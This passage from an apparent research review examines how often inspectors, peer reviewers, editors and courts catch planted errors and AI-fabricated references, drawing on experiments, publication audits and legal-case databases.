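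A machine can have a similar effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that an industrial robot had supposedly inspected first, with marks around the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter had no mark. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five (a miss rate of about 15%), and students working after the robot found 3.30 (about 34%).

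The students who followed the robot spent just as long on each board, uncovered just as much of it, and said they had put in a lot of effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager can't tell from the time spent whether a second check is any good.

The prevalence effect could have produced the same result without any loafing. The students working alone had dozens of defects to find before the last quarter. Those who followed the robot had looked at 240 boards without an unmarked defect, so they had good reason to think that such defects were rare or did not exist. The test was also small, with five defects per student.

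Second inspectors seem to check less when they can see the first inspector's verdicts. In an earlier study by Cymek and Manzey, people doing several tasks at once checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, but as much as people working alone when they could not. Cymek's mammogram study found a weaker effect. Second inspectors who saw a partner's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but they did not find significantly fewer targets than people working alone. This may be because they had no other task.

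Loafing can cancel the whole benefit of adding a second person. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* found this in pairs monitoring an automated system. When the members of a pair expected feedback on their own performance, each monitored about as well as a person working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

Hospitals rely heavily on double checks, especially for medicines. The interview studies Cymek cites describe how these checks can fail because staff feel less responsible, skip them when short of time, or defer to a senior colleague. Interviews cannot establish how many errors get through as a result. Some studies of double reading of mammograms found that it detected slightly more cancers, while others found no gain, or a gain that false alarms outweighed.

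### From parts to references

The vigilance decrement is probably a minor problem for someone checking the references in a single paper, because the list stays in view and the checker sets the pace. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. The 1995 meta-analysis also predicts almost no decline for a slow task in which people compare symbols that are all in front of them, and checking whether references exist is roughly that kind of task.

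The circuit-board experiment had a similar result. Over about 90 minutes, the students sped up from 19 seconds per board to 11. Yet those working alone found 85% of the five test defects in the last quarter of the session, compared with 80% of all defects over the whole session.

A production editor who handled 20 papers a day, each with 40 references, would need over 13 hours to spend a minute on each reference, so the editor has to hurry or skip some. The work is also monotonous, with few false references to find and little feedback. See and colleagues recommend a limit of two hours for continuous inspection, and Mackworth's results suggest taking breaks well before that. Inspectors do best when they search for one kind of defect at a time, so it may be better to check that all the references exist before checking whether they support the claims they are cited for.

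A second editor helps most when the two editors miss different references. This is hard to arrange when they skim, because a convincing fake will look fine to both, or when they do a support check and neither knows the field. It is much easier with look-ups. Suppose each editor has time to look up a fifth of a document's references. If both choose the ones that look odd, they may cover little more than 20% between them. If each chooses at random, they will cover about 36%, and if they divide the list beforehand, they will cover 40%. Dividing the list also makes each editor responsible for particular references, which journals rarely do when they send a paper to several reviewers.

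## Errors planted in manuscripts, spreadsheets and proofs

Journals usually ask a few outside experts to look for faults in a paper before publishing it. Two medical journals have tested how well this works by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many each reviewer reported. Reviewing a manuscript is more like checking citations than searching bags or circuit boards is, because reviewers read text and judge whether its claims are sound.

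### What reviewers found in doctored papers

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. On average, the reviewers found about a third of the major errors. Those who recommended rejection found 39%, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%.

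In the same test, 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions. Both were in the manuscript, so the reviewers needed no outside knowledge. Checking whether a cited source supports a claim requires much the same comparison, but the reader has to find the source first.

Reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) did no better. Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper the journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, introduced eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers and got 221 reports. According to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, the median reviewer commented on two of the eight, and nobody commented on more than five.

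The BMJ later ran a larger test with three papers describing randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33% of the major errors in each.

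Some reviewers were much better than others. If every reviewer had a 29% chance of finding each error in the first paper, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article that criticises peer review, gives the actual figure as 1.9, so the reviewers must have differed in skill or effort as well as luck.

These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to go on. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer in the eight-weakness test recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller review.

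But stopping early can't explain most of the misses, because the reviewers who did not reject the papers found even fewer errors, and they had every reason to mention a serious flaw if they had seen one. In the three BMJ papers, reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a way of allocating patients that can make the groups differ from the start. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

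Early stopping matters more for references. A reviewer who has found a fatal flaw in the methods is unlikely to look up citations, and an editor who rejects the paper has no need to correct them. If the authors send it to another journal, the false references will still be in it.

### Training and instructions

The BMJ test was also a trial of training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The reviewers assessed the first paper before any training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months later.

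| Major errors found, of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find almost one more error in the second paper, but they still missed about two thirds of the errors. In the third paper, trained reviewers found only about half an error more than untrained ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' first scores. The benefit may have shrunk rather than vanished. About four in five people in each training group had expected the training to improve their reviews.

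Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, with 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group rejecting the second paper, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right answer, but the trial included no sound papers, so training may have made reviewers more willing to criticise without making them better at telling flawed papers from sound ones.

A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. It also finds that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods and results. Emails reminding people to verify their sources might also have little effect.

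Knowing that they are in a study doesn't seem to make reviewers more careful either. In Godlee's test, two groups received the paper with the authors' names showing and were asked for unsigned comments, but only one group knew it was in a study. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many weaknesses they found. Telling reviewers that they are in a study is a weaker prompt than telling them that someone has planted errors, so the test doesn't show whether a specific warning would help.

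### Spreadsheets

People find more errors when looking for them is their only task. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), students inspected a spreadsheet with planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors, and groups found 83%.

The students found about twice the share of errors that the medical reviewers did. The comparison is loose, because a wrong formula is very different from a badly designed trial. The students only had to look for errors, while a reviewer also has to judge whether a paper is new, important and clearly written. The students also had everything they needed in front of them, so 63% is a fairly favourable result for one careful person.

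If the three members of a group had each missed 37% of the errors independently, the group would have missed only about 5% (0.37³ ≈ 0.05) instead of 17%. As in factory inspection, some errors were presumably hard for everyone to find. Groups can also reject a correct finding after discussing it.

Panko has also warned that people are particularly bad at noticing omissions, such as a cost someone forgot to include in a spreadsheet. Inspectors can read a wrong formula, but they can notice a missing cost only by working out independently what the spreadsheet should contain.

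### Misspellings, wrong words and one's own writing

Typos differ in a similar way. A proofreader can see that "trcak" is wrong without reading the rest of the sentence, because it isn't a word, but has to follow the sentence to notice "trial" where the writer meant "trail".

Schotter and colleagues (2014) tracked people's eyes as they proofread for either wrong words or non-words. When people looked for wrong words, a word's predictability from its context affected their reading times more than it did in ordinary reading. This increase did not appear when they looked for non-words. People evidently adapt how they read to the errors they expect, so someone looking for misspellings may not read in a way that would reveal a wrong word.

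People can miss an error of meaning even when they know the right answer. In a 1981 experiment, Erickson and Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answered "two", although they knew the story is about Noah. Moses is similar enough to Noah that the question seems right. A knowledgeable reader may likewise miss a false reference that attaches an expert's name to a plausible title in that expert's field.

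In 1993 Daneman and Stainton found that students caught fewer errors in their own essays than in other people's, probably because they knew too well what the text was meant to say. It is unclear whether someone checking a chatbot's draft is more like a writer or an outside reader. The user didn't write the draft, but after revising it ten times may know it as well as an author would.

### Errors that leave no mark on the page

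In the BMJ papers, reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. A reviewer can find biased randomisation by reading the methods section carefully, but has to know earlier research or look it up to judge how a study fits with it.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which fits Panko's warning about people. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system noted that it was missing. Litvak had tried to make the errors hard to catch after the models easily caught a first set. The study did not count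 false alarms.

A well-formed fabricated reference is even harder to spot than an omission. A careful reader can sometimes infer from the rest of a paper that something is missing, but nothing else in the paper would show that Harrow and Lindqvist never wrote the article on night shifts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that Walters and Wilder often found real authors' names attached to invented titles in their 2023 test of ChatGPT, so recognising the names doesn't establish that a reference is real.

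Readers who know the literature well may still notice that a cited paper is unfamiliar. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references at computational linguistics conferences, argues that such references are nearly impossible to detect by eye outside the reader's own field. It also reports that matching titles against a database is enough to detect them.

### Invented references in front of expert readers

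The most direct test would be to plant a known number of fabricated references in a manuscript, send it out for ordinary review and count the reviewers who noticed. Kadi and Aslaner (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT's abilities in medical article writing and peer review*, came close to this in early 2023. They had ChatGPT write 15 case reports, which are short accounts of individual patients, and asked for at least three real references in each. But 65% of the references did not exist. The fake references had titles that suited the subject, but their identifiers led to papers on unrelated topics.

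Kadi and Aslaner sent the reports to 30 emergency medicine specialists, two per report, and asked them to follow their normal review procedure. They did not mention AI to the reviewers. A third of the reviewers rated the references as good. Ten reviewers added comments, and five of the comments were about incorrect references.

If the five comments came from five different people, about one reviewer in six wrote that something was wrong with the references. The true share who noticed could be higher, because comments were optional and two thirds of the reviewers rated the references only fair or poor. But those ratings may reflect other complaints, since most of the real references were more than ten years old. The paper also states that "the reviewers" found most of the references to be non-existent, without giving a number. This is very unlikely to mean all the reviewers, given how many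 rated the references as good.

These reviewers probably looked up very few references. Since 65% of the references were fake, a reviewer who looked up two at random would have found at least one fake about 88% of the time (1 − 0.35² ≈ 0.88), assuming the fakes were spread fairly evenly across the reports. The third of reviewers who rated the references as good most likely looked up none, or at most one.

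Most manuscripts with fabricated references are much harder to catch. In *HalluCitation Matters*, about two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspect references. If a paper has one fake among 40 references, a reader who looks up two at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

In *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology* (Abani, Volk and colleagues, 2023), thirteen specialists, who were co-authors of the article, compared three pairs of texts. In each pair, a person had written one text and ChatGPT had written the other, which included invented references. The specialists had to say which was which without using the internet, books or papers.

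From the abstracts alone, four of the thirteen specialists got the first pair right, seven the second and four the third. After they also read the introductions and reference lists, those numbers rose to nine, ten and nine. The second pair covered the subject they knew best. One specialist became suspicious because the authors' names, such as Davis, Johnson and Smith, seemed generic. The same specialist found the references hard to assess on a topic outside their own research.

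This is weak evidence about references, because the specialists were judging who wrote the text and saw the introduction and references together. They also knew they were looking for AI writing, which ordinary reviewers usually don't. Even so, between three and four of the thirteen failed to identify each AI text.

False references can remain even when people are taught and told to check them. At the University of Michigan, students in two chemistry courses wrote essays with AI tools and had to check every reference the tools suggested. A librarian warned them about invented references and showed them how to verify one. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* reports that 47% of the 456 AI-generated references had at least one false element, and that false references remained in 49% of the students' final reports.

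The library counts a real article with the wrong year or volume as "fabricated", so many of the surviving errors may have been clerical. The 49% is also a share of reports rather than of references. A student who fixed nine out of ten false references would count the same as one who fixed none, so the figure does not give a catch rate. Many students clearly did a lot of checking, and they often reported spending more than an hour on it. Some complained that none of the references on their topic existed. The library suggests that errors may have survived because of time pressure, overconfidence or disengagement, but it did not measure whether students skipped the look-up, misjudged what they found or never fixed the entry.

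## Fabricated references in scientific papers

Before a journal publishes a scientific paper, its authors, an editor and usually two or three reviewers have a chance to look up each reference, so more people could catch a fabricated one than in a student essay. Nobody knows how many fabricated references authors submit, but researchers have begun counting the ones that reach readers, and in two cases have compared papers before and after a check.

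### References that match nothing

The largest count comes from Yin's team, which estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. The researchers collected 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. These came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The rest were a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers.

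A program searched two large databases for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the others cited web pages or had titles that the program had copied incorrectly from the file. After the researchers dealt with these, 1.54% were still unmatched, and a Google Scholar search found some of those.

A real reference can match nothing, for example because it cites an obscure journal, so the researchers did not try to say which references were fabricated. The unmatched share had held steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They took that level as the normal rate of failed matches and attributed the excess since then to language models. If, hypothetically, 10 in every 1,000 references went unmatched before 2023 and 14 do now, they would count 4 in every 1,000 as fabricated.

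By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued until December.

The method would also count references as fabricated if they had become harder to match since 2022 for some other reason. This probably explains little of the rise, because the excess is larger in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing, and in individual papers that show them. Overall, the method probably undercounts fabrication, because it checked only titles and so passed any real title that a language model had attached to the wrong people. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) found 30 fabricated references in recent computing education papers, and 17 of them combined a real title with at least some invented authors. One listed a real 2023 paper on AI code generation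 under the names of three prominent researchers who had not written it.

Fabricated references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reviewer is therefore usually looking for just one or two fakes among sound references.

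Authors with less experience of the literature also seem more likely to submit fabricated references. Last-named authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Fabricated references were also more common in papers with one or a few authors, where fewer people could have noticed them.

### Before and after a check

Moderators at arXiv, helped by software, screen manuscripts before posting them. Yin's team obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts did not exist, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the team estimates that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation.

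Moderators did not necessarily recognise the other 21% as fabricated, since they do not audit reference lists. They reject manuscripts for other faults, and those manuscripts tend to contain more fabricated references. The 21% and the ratio of 4.5 together imply that rejected manuscripts held only about 6% of all submitted references, though this estimate is rough because the ratio is for August 2025 alone. Moderation therefore removes far more fabricated references than random rejection would, but moderators could have achieved this without looking up any references.

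A rejected manuscript can also be published elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Paper rejected for AI, fake references published elsewhere with hardly anything changed* (2025) describes a manuscript submitted to the *Journal of Radio and Audio Media*. Ewart, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, noticed that several of its references were fake, including one to a work attributed to her. After the rejection, a Russian journal published a nearly identical version with one word of the title changed.

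The second comparison is closer to a test of peer review. Yin's team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

That 15% is a rough estimate of the share of fabricated references that journals catch. It covers only preprints that a journal went on to publish, so it leaves out any papers that editors rejected because of their references. Counting those would make journals look better. On the other hand, some authors will have found the fake themselves, or cut the paragraph containing it for another reason, and journals deserve no credit for that. Any real but obscure works among the unmatched references would also rightly survive, making the survival rate look worse than it is.

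A journal's standing offers only modest protection against fabricated references. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had clearly fewer of them and the least influential tenth had clearly more. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

Grounded AI sells reference-checking software to publishers. According to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, the software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. This suggests that publishers stop most of them, which seems to contradict the evidence above.

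Both figures could be right. If journals remove most fabricated references by rejecting the papers that contain them, the number would fall steeply between submission and publication, but the bioRxiv comparison would not show the drop. The company's figure is also imprecise, because it comes from pilot schemes with publishers and counts flags rather than confirmed fakes. Taking the two figures together, I think journals keep out many papers with fabricated references but rarely fix the references in the papers they accept.

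### The audit in The Lancet

Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, began counting fabricated references after he nearly published one. According to Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, he had used an AI tool to polish a manuscript. A few weeks after he submitted it, the journal asked about one of the references, a nonexistent source that the tool had inserted.

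Topaz told a Chinese reporter, 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that he had checked all the citations because he knew that such tools invent them, but had still missed this one through several rounds of revision. He may have overlooked it, or the tool may have added it after he checked. An author who revises with AI therefore has to check the citations in the final version.

His team then searched about 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had added between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team published these results in *The Lancet* in May 2026.

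Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* and the medical news service HealthDay both give a total of 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives 4,406, which looks like the same number with two digits swapped by mistake. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, although one had 18 among its 30 references.

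This audit's results differ much more from those of Yin's team, which estimated 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in three years. As a share of all references, the estimate from Yin's team is roughly 20 times as high.

This is probably partly because Topaz's team left out more than a fifth of the 125 million references it collected. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article points out that these had no working identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers give an article), and that fakes are especially likely to be among them. The team also tried hard to avoid false alarms, which usually means missing some fakes.

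A third audit suggests that the true rate is well above Topaz's figure. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature* and Grounded AI randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers put out in 2025. Software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one publication that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, seven times the rate in Topaz's audit for the same year, and the 3,900 or so publications not checked by hand may include more. The sample covered all subjects rather than medicine alone, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

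Topaz's results are therefore better evidence that fabricated references have increased than of how common they are, since the team applied the same method to every year. Topaz told 林 that a biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers from early 2026 mostly reflect authors' habits and the AI models of mid-2025. If newer models do invent fewer references, the drop will appear in published papers only after a delay.

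### Why so few papers get corrected

At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. They had corrected, retracted or otherwise marked the remaining papers, about 45 in total. Most publishers probably did not know about the fabricated references, and many of the papers were only a few months old. The figure is therefore better evidence of how rarely anyone checks references than of how publishers respond when someone reports a fake.

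One reported case was resolved fairly quickly. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to his preprint. He reported it in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and the journal corrected the reference in March. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that the authors had independently verified the references ChatGPT suggested, and that this one had slipped in during drafting.

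Cabanac and Ewart each recognised a fake reference because it carried their own name. Researchers are best placed to spot such fakes because they know what they have written. Prominent researchers may have more chances to do so. Yin's team found that real researchers named in fabricated references on arXiv have published, on average, 69% more papers than those named in comparable real references. But many fakes name people who do not exist, and researchers usually learn that they have been cited only after publication.

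### What audits of computer science conferences found

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review papers as journals do. *HalluCitation Matters* covers 17,842 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers with suspicious references. The researchers checked these by hand and found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

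At the last of these conferences, in late 2025, the rate was 3.3% (60 papers) in the main programme and 5.3% in the workshops, which are less selective. These counts are probably low, because the software checked only references that mentioned arXiv or a computational linguistics venue.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period. It examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences, held between 2020 and 2025. The researchers' software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 assistants spent about a month checking. More than half turned out to be real, but the researchers judged 739 to be invalid. They found no trace of 603 of these, and the other 136 cited real works but contained serious errors, such as a wrong title. About 1.1% of the papers had at least one invalid reference.

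At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, the figure was 1.5%. One reference in a NeurIPS 2025 paper credits "Alex Brown and James Wilson" with an article on watermarking source code, in a journal called *Journal of Software Engineering*. Similarly generic names made one veterinary specialist suspicious of ChatGPT's references. The software company GPTZero separately reported 100 hallucinated references in papers that NeurIPS accepted that year.

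*GHOSTCITE* found that between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers a year had an invalid reference from 2020 to 2024, rising to 1.61% in 2025. The earlier rate would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. People also copy mistakes. Sixteen papers cited a machine learning paper called AugMix under the same wrong title, which *GHOSTCITE* traced to the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers. All sixteen got through review, although the correct title is at the top of the AugMix paper.

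| Audit | Papers | Share with at least one false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team, as reported by Retraction Watch | Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.22% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Publications from five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.6%, including serious errors |
| Denny and colleagues | A computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% |
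| *HalluCitation Matters* | Computational linguistics conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |

The audits counted different things and varied in thoroughness, so the ranking means little. But apart from Topaz's, they produced fairly similar estimates, with about 2% of recent papers containing at least one fabricated reference.

### From a model's list to a manuscript

These shares are far smaller than the rates at which models invent references in tests. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science, half of the 331,809 usable references were invalid. The invalid share was higher for references with more recent dates, rising from 28% of those dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025.

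The test was harsh because the prompt required an exact number of references and did not allow an empty list, so a model that could recall only seven suitable papers had to invent the rest or disobey. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers used a third-party service and could not be sure that its web search setting gave the models their full search tools.

The 50% is a share of references and the 2% is a share of papers, so the gap between them doesn't show that people catch nearly all the fakes. More importantly, nobody knows how many references authors take from a model. Many authors use AI only to polish their prose, and those who do ask for references may discard most of them for reasons other than being fake.

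### What reviewers say they check

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers about their habits and received 97 responses. They excluded three people who claimed both to check everything and to often paste references without checking. Only 30 of the remaining 94 answered the questions about reviewing, so the percentages for those questions are rough.

Seven of the 30 reviewers said they check the reference section carefully, 18 said they skim it, and five said they do not check it. Twenty-eight look for important work that the authors failed to cite, while only about ten check whether the cited papers exist.

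In the same survey, two respondents said they frequently clicked on DOI links in submissions to verify that a paper existed, 13 said occasionally, nine rarely and six never. This is the closest thing to a look-up rate for peer review, and it suggests that the rate is very low. Even the two who click frequently may open only a few links per paper. People also tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and those who volunteer for a survey about citations probably care more about them than most.

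Twenty-four of the 30 reviewers had never suspected that a submission contained fake references. Some of them must have reviewed papers with fake references. Reviewers who rarely open links see little evidence that fakes are common, so they have little reason to open more.

Of the 75 surveyed authors who use AI for research, 65 said they always verify a reference that an AI tool suggests, even if it looks perfect. But 39 of all 94 respondents admitted they had pasted a reference from the internet without checking its content, and 13 of them said they did so often. Xu and colleagues infer from this that people exaggerate how much they verify. They may be right, but the answers don't strictly conflict, since someone can check everything a chatbot suggests and still trust what they copy from a website.

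Finding a fake reference does not always lead to a correction either. When asked what they do about a suspicious or clearly fake reference in a published paper, 36 respondents said they contact the editors or conference chairs, 24 said they contact the authors, and another 40 said they verify it privately and take no action.

The paper also claims in its discussion that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates than those who did not, but its survey does not support this. The survey was a questionnaire, so participants did not insert any citations. None of its 40 questions asked how many invalid citations a person had used, and the results do not compare the two groups. Only 11 people said they did not use AI, so any comparison would have been weak. The claim may well be true, but it would need evidence from elsewhere. A reviewer could have noticed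 the problem by comparing the discussion with the survey tables.

### Editors who look

Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism-detection software to compare each submission's references with published bibliographies, then checks by hand any reference that matches only in part or in an unusual way. She did not do this before 2025.

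A quarter is nearly ten times the highest share in the table above. Her field probably explains some of the difference, since SSRN, which covers the social sciences, had by far the highest excess of unmatched references. Submissions also include weak papers that would never have been published. Reviewers rarely open links, so an editor who relied on them to catch fabricated references would probably have found far fewer than 25 such papers in a month.

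Her result covers one month at one journal. It shows that an editor with ordinary tools can find many fabricated references, but nobody has searched the other 75 submissions for fakes she missed, so her catch rate is unknown. Her method also could not detect when authors had misrepresented a real paper.

Other publishers and conferences have started similar checks. Frontiers, a large publisher, flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some of these prove harmless. For ICLR 2026, an AI conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The conference chairs said that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. They said they rejected every manuscript in which they confirmed a fabricated reference, but would not say how many they rejected.

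All five publishers in the *Nature* analysis said they check references during screening and editing. Each had still published more than five papers or chapters with references the journalists could not validate.

### Penalties and the duty to check

Penalties for authors are becoming harsher. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv plans long bans for people whose manuscripts contain fabricated references, and that some computing education venues can now reject a paper without review for having one. Johnston bars authors from resubmitting a paper to her journal if she finds a fabricated reference in it. Springer Nature withdraws submissions with fabricated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct.

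The main dispute over papers already in print is whether to retract or correct them. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary on Topaz's audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In their view, authors are responsible for everything in their papers, and retractions might make other authors check more carefully.

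David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision to correct or retract a paper should depend on the fabricated reference's role in it. A fake reference that supports a passing remark in the introduction doesn't affect the results. In a literature review, the cited studies are the data, so inventing one is much like inventing a measurement. Resnik and his colleague Mohammad Hosseini have argued that this can be misconduct. Topaz also favours correction when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. In his audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, so automatic retraction would mostly affect papers whose findings may be sound.

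Resnik has the better argument about individual papers, because readers are meant to disregard a retracted paper's findings, even though those findings may be sound. Bauchner and Rivara's point about deterrence is harder to dismiss, but a ban or a public correction could deter authors too.

The underlying question in these disputes is who should check the references. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 91.5% of respondents gave authors the primary responsibility for verifying references, and only 3.2% gave it to reviewers. This makes practical sense because authors chose the works and should already have read them, so they can check a list of 40 references faster than anyone else. If three reviewers each checked the list instead, the work would take at least three times as long in total, and most of that time would go to papers with no fabricated references.

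The counterargument is that making authors responsible for checking references does not ensure that they check them or that they catch the fakes. Topaz checked his references and still submitted a fake. The psychologist who sent a journal the wrong draft told Retraction Watch that she, the reviewers and the journal all failed to catch the false references in time. *HalluCitation Matters* adds that authors who never used AI can still pick up a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. It therefore opposes automatic penalties and calls for conferences to agree first on preventive measures, such as tools that let authors check their reference lists before submitting.

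Denny and colleagues propose that authors verify every reference, conferences and journals check the submissions that seem most at risk, and publishers provide checking tools and correct their own faulty records. Reviewers would not have to audit whole reference lists. Topaz's team goes further and wants publishers to run an automated check on every submission before peer review.

Authors would still be responsible for their references if the work were shared in this way, and penalties would be more effective, because a ban deters people only if they think someone will find a fabricated reference. In Topaz's audit, publishers had acted on fewer than one in fifty of the affected papers, so an author who skips the check currently runs little risk at most journals.

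## Invented cases in court filings

People should be most likely to catch invented citations in court. The opposing side gains by exposing them, and the judge should read the cited cases before relying on them. Lawyers who file false citations also risk more than scientific authors do, because a court can fine or suspend them.

### The chain in *Mata v. Avianca*

In the first well-known case, a passenger sued an airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court they could not find several of the decisions. The judge could not find them either and ordered the passenger's lawyers to supply copies. The lawyers responded with texts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges named on the fake opinions, according to Charlotin's *AI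 Hallucination Cases*, a public database.

The lawyers who filed the brief did not check it properly, but the opponent and the judge did. Eight days before the *Mata* ruling, another US court had found several fake citations in a filing by a plaintiff who had no lawyer, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

It is easy to check whether a cited case exists, because a typical US citation gives the volume and page where the decision begins. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a false citation, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Unpublished rulings are harder to check, because confirming that one does not exist may require a paid database such as Westlaw. Otherwise, anyone who looks up an invented case should recognise it as false, so the catch rate depends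 mostly on whether anyone looks.

### 2,334 cases and no denominator

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started his database in April 2025. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 2,334 by 23 November 2026. About two thirds of the cases are American, according to an October count by Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor.

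The database covers only errors that somebody caught. With a few exceptions, Charlotin adds a case when a court has found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. A case does not qualify if the opponent complains but the judge ignores the complaint.

Even some of the errors that courts catch will be missing. Volunteers find many of the cases by setting alerts for phrases such as "nonexistent cases" in legal databases, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*. That works only if the judge writes an opinion and a database includes it. Only one of the 11 opinions in *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, came from a state trial court. State trial courts handle the vast majority of US cases, but their opinions rarely reach Westlaw.

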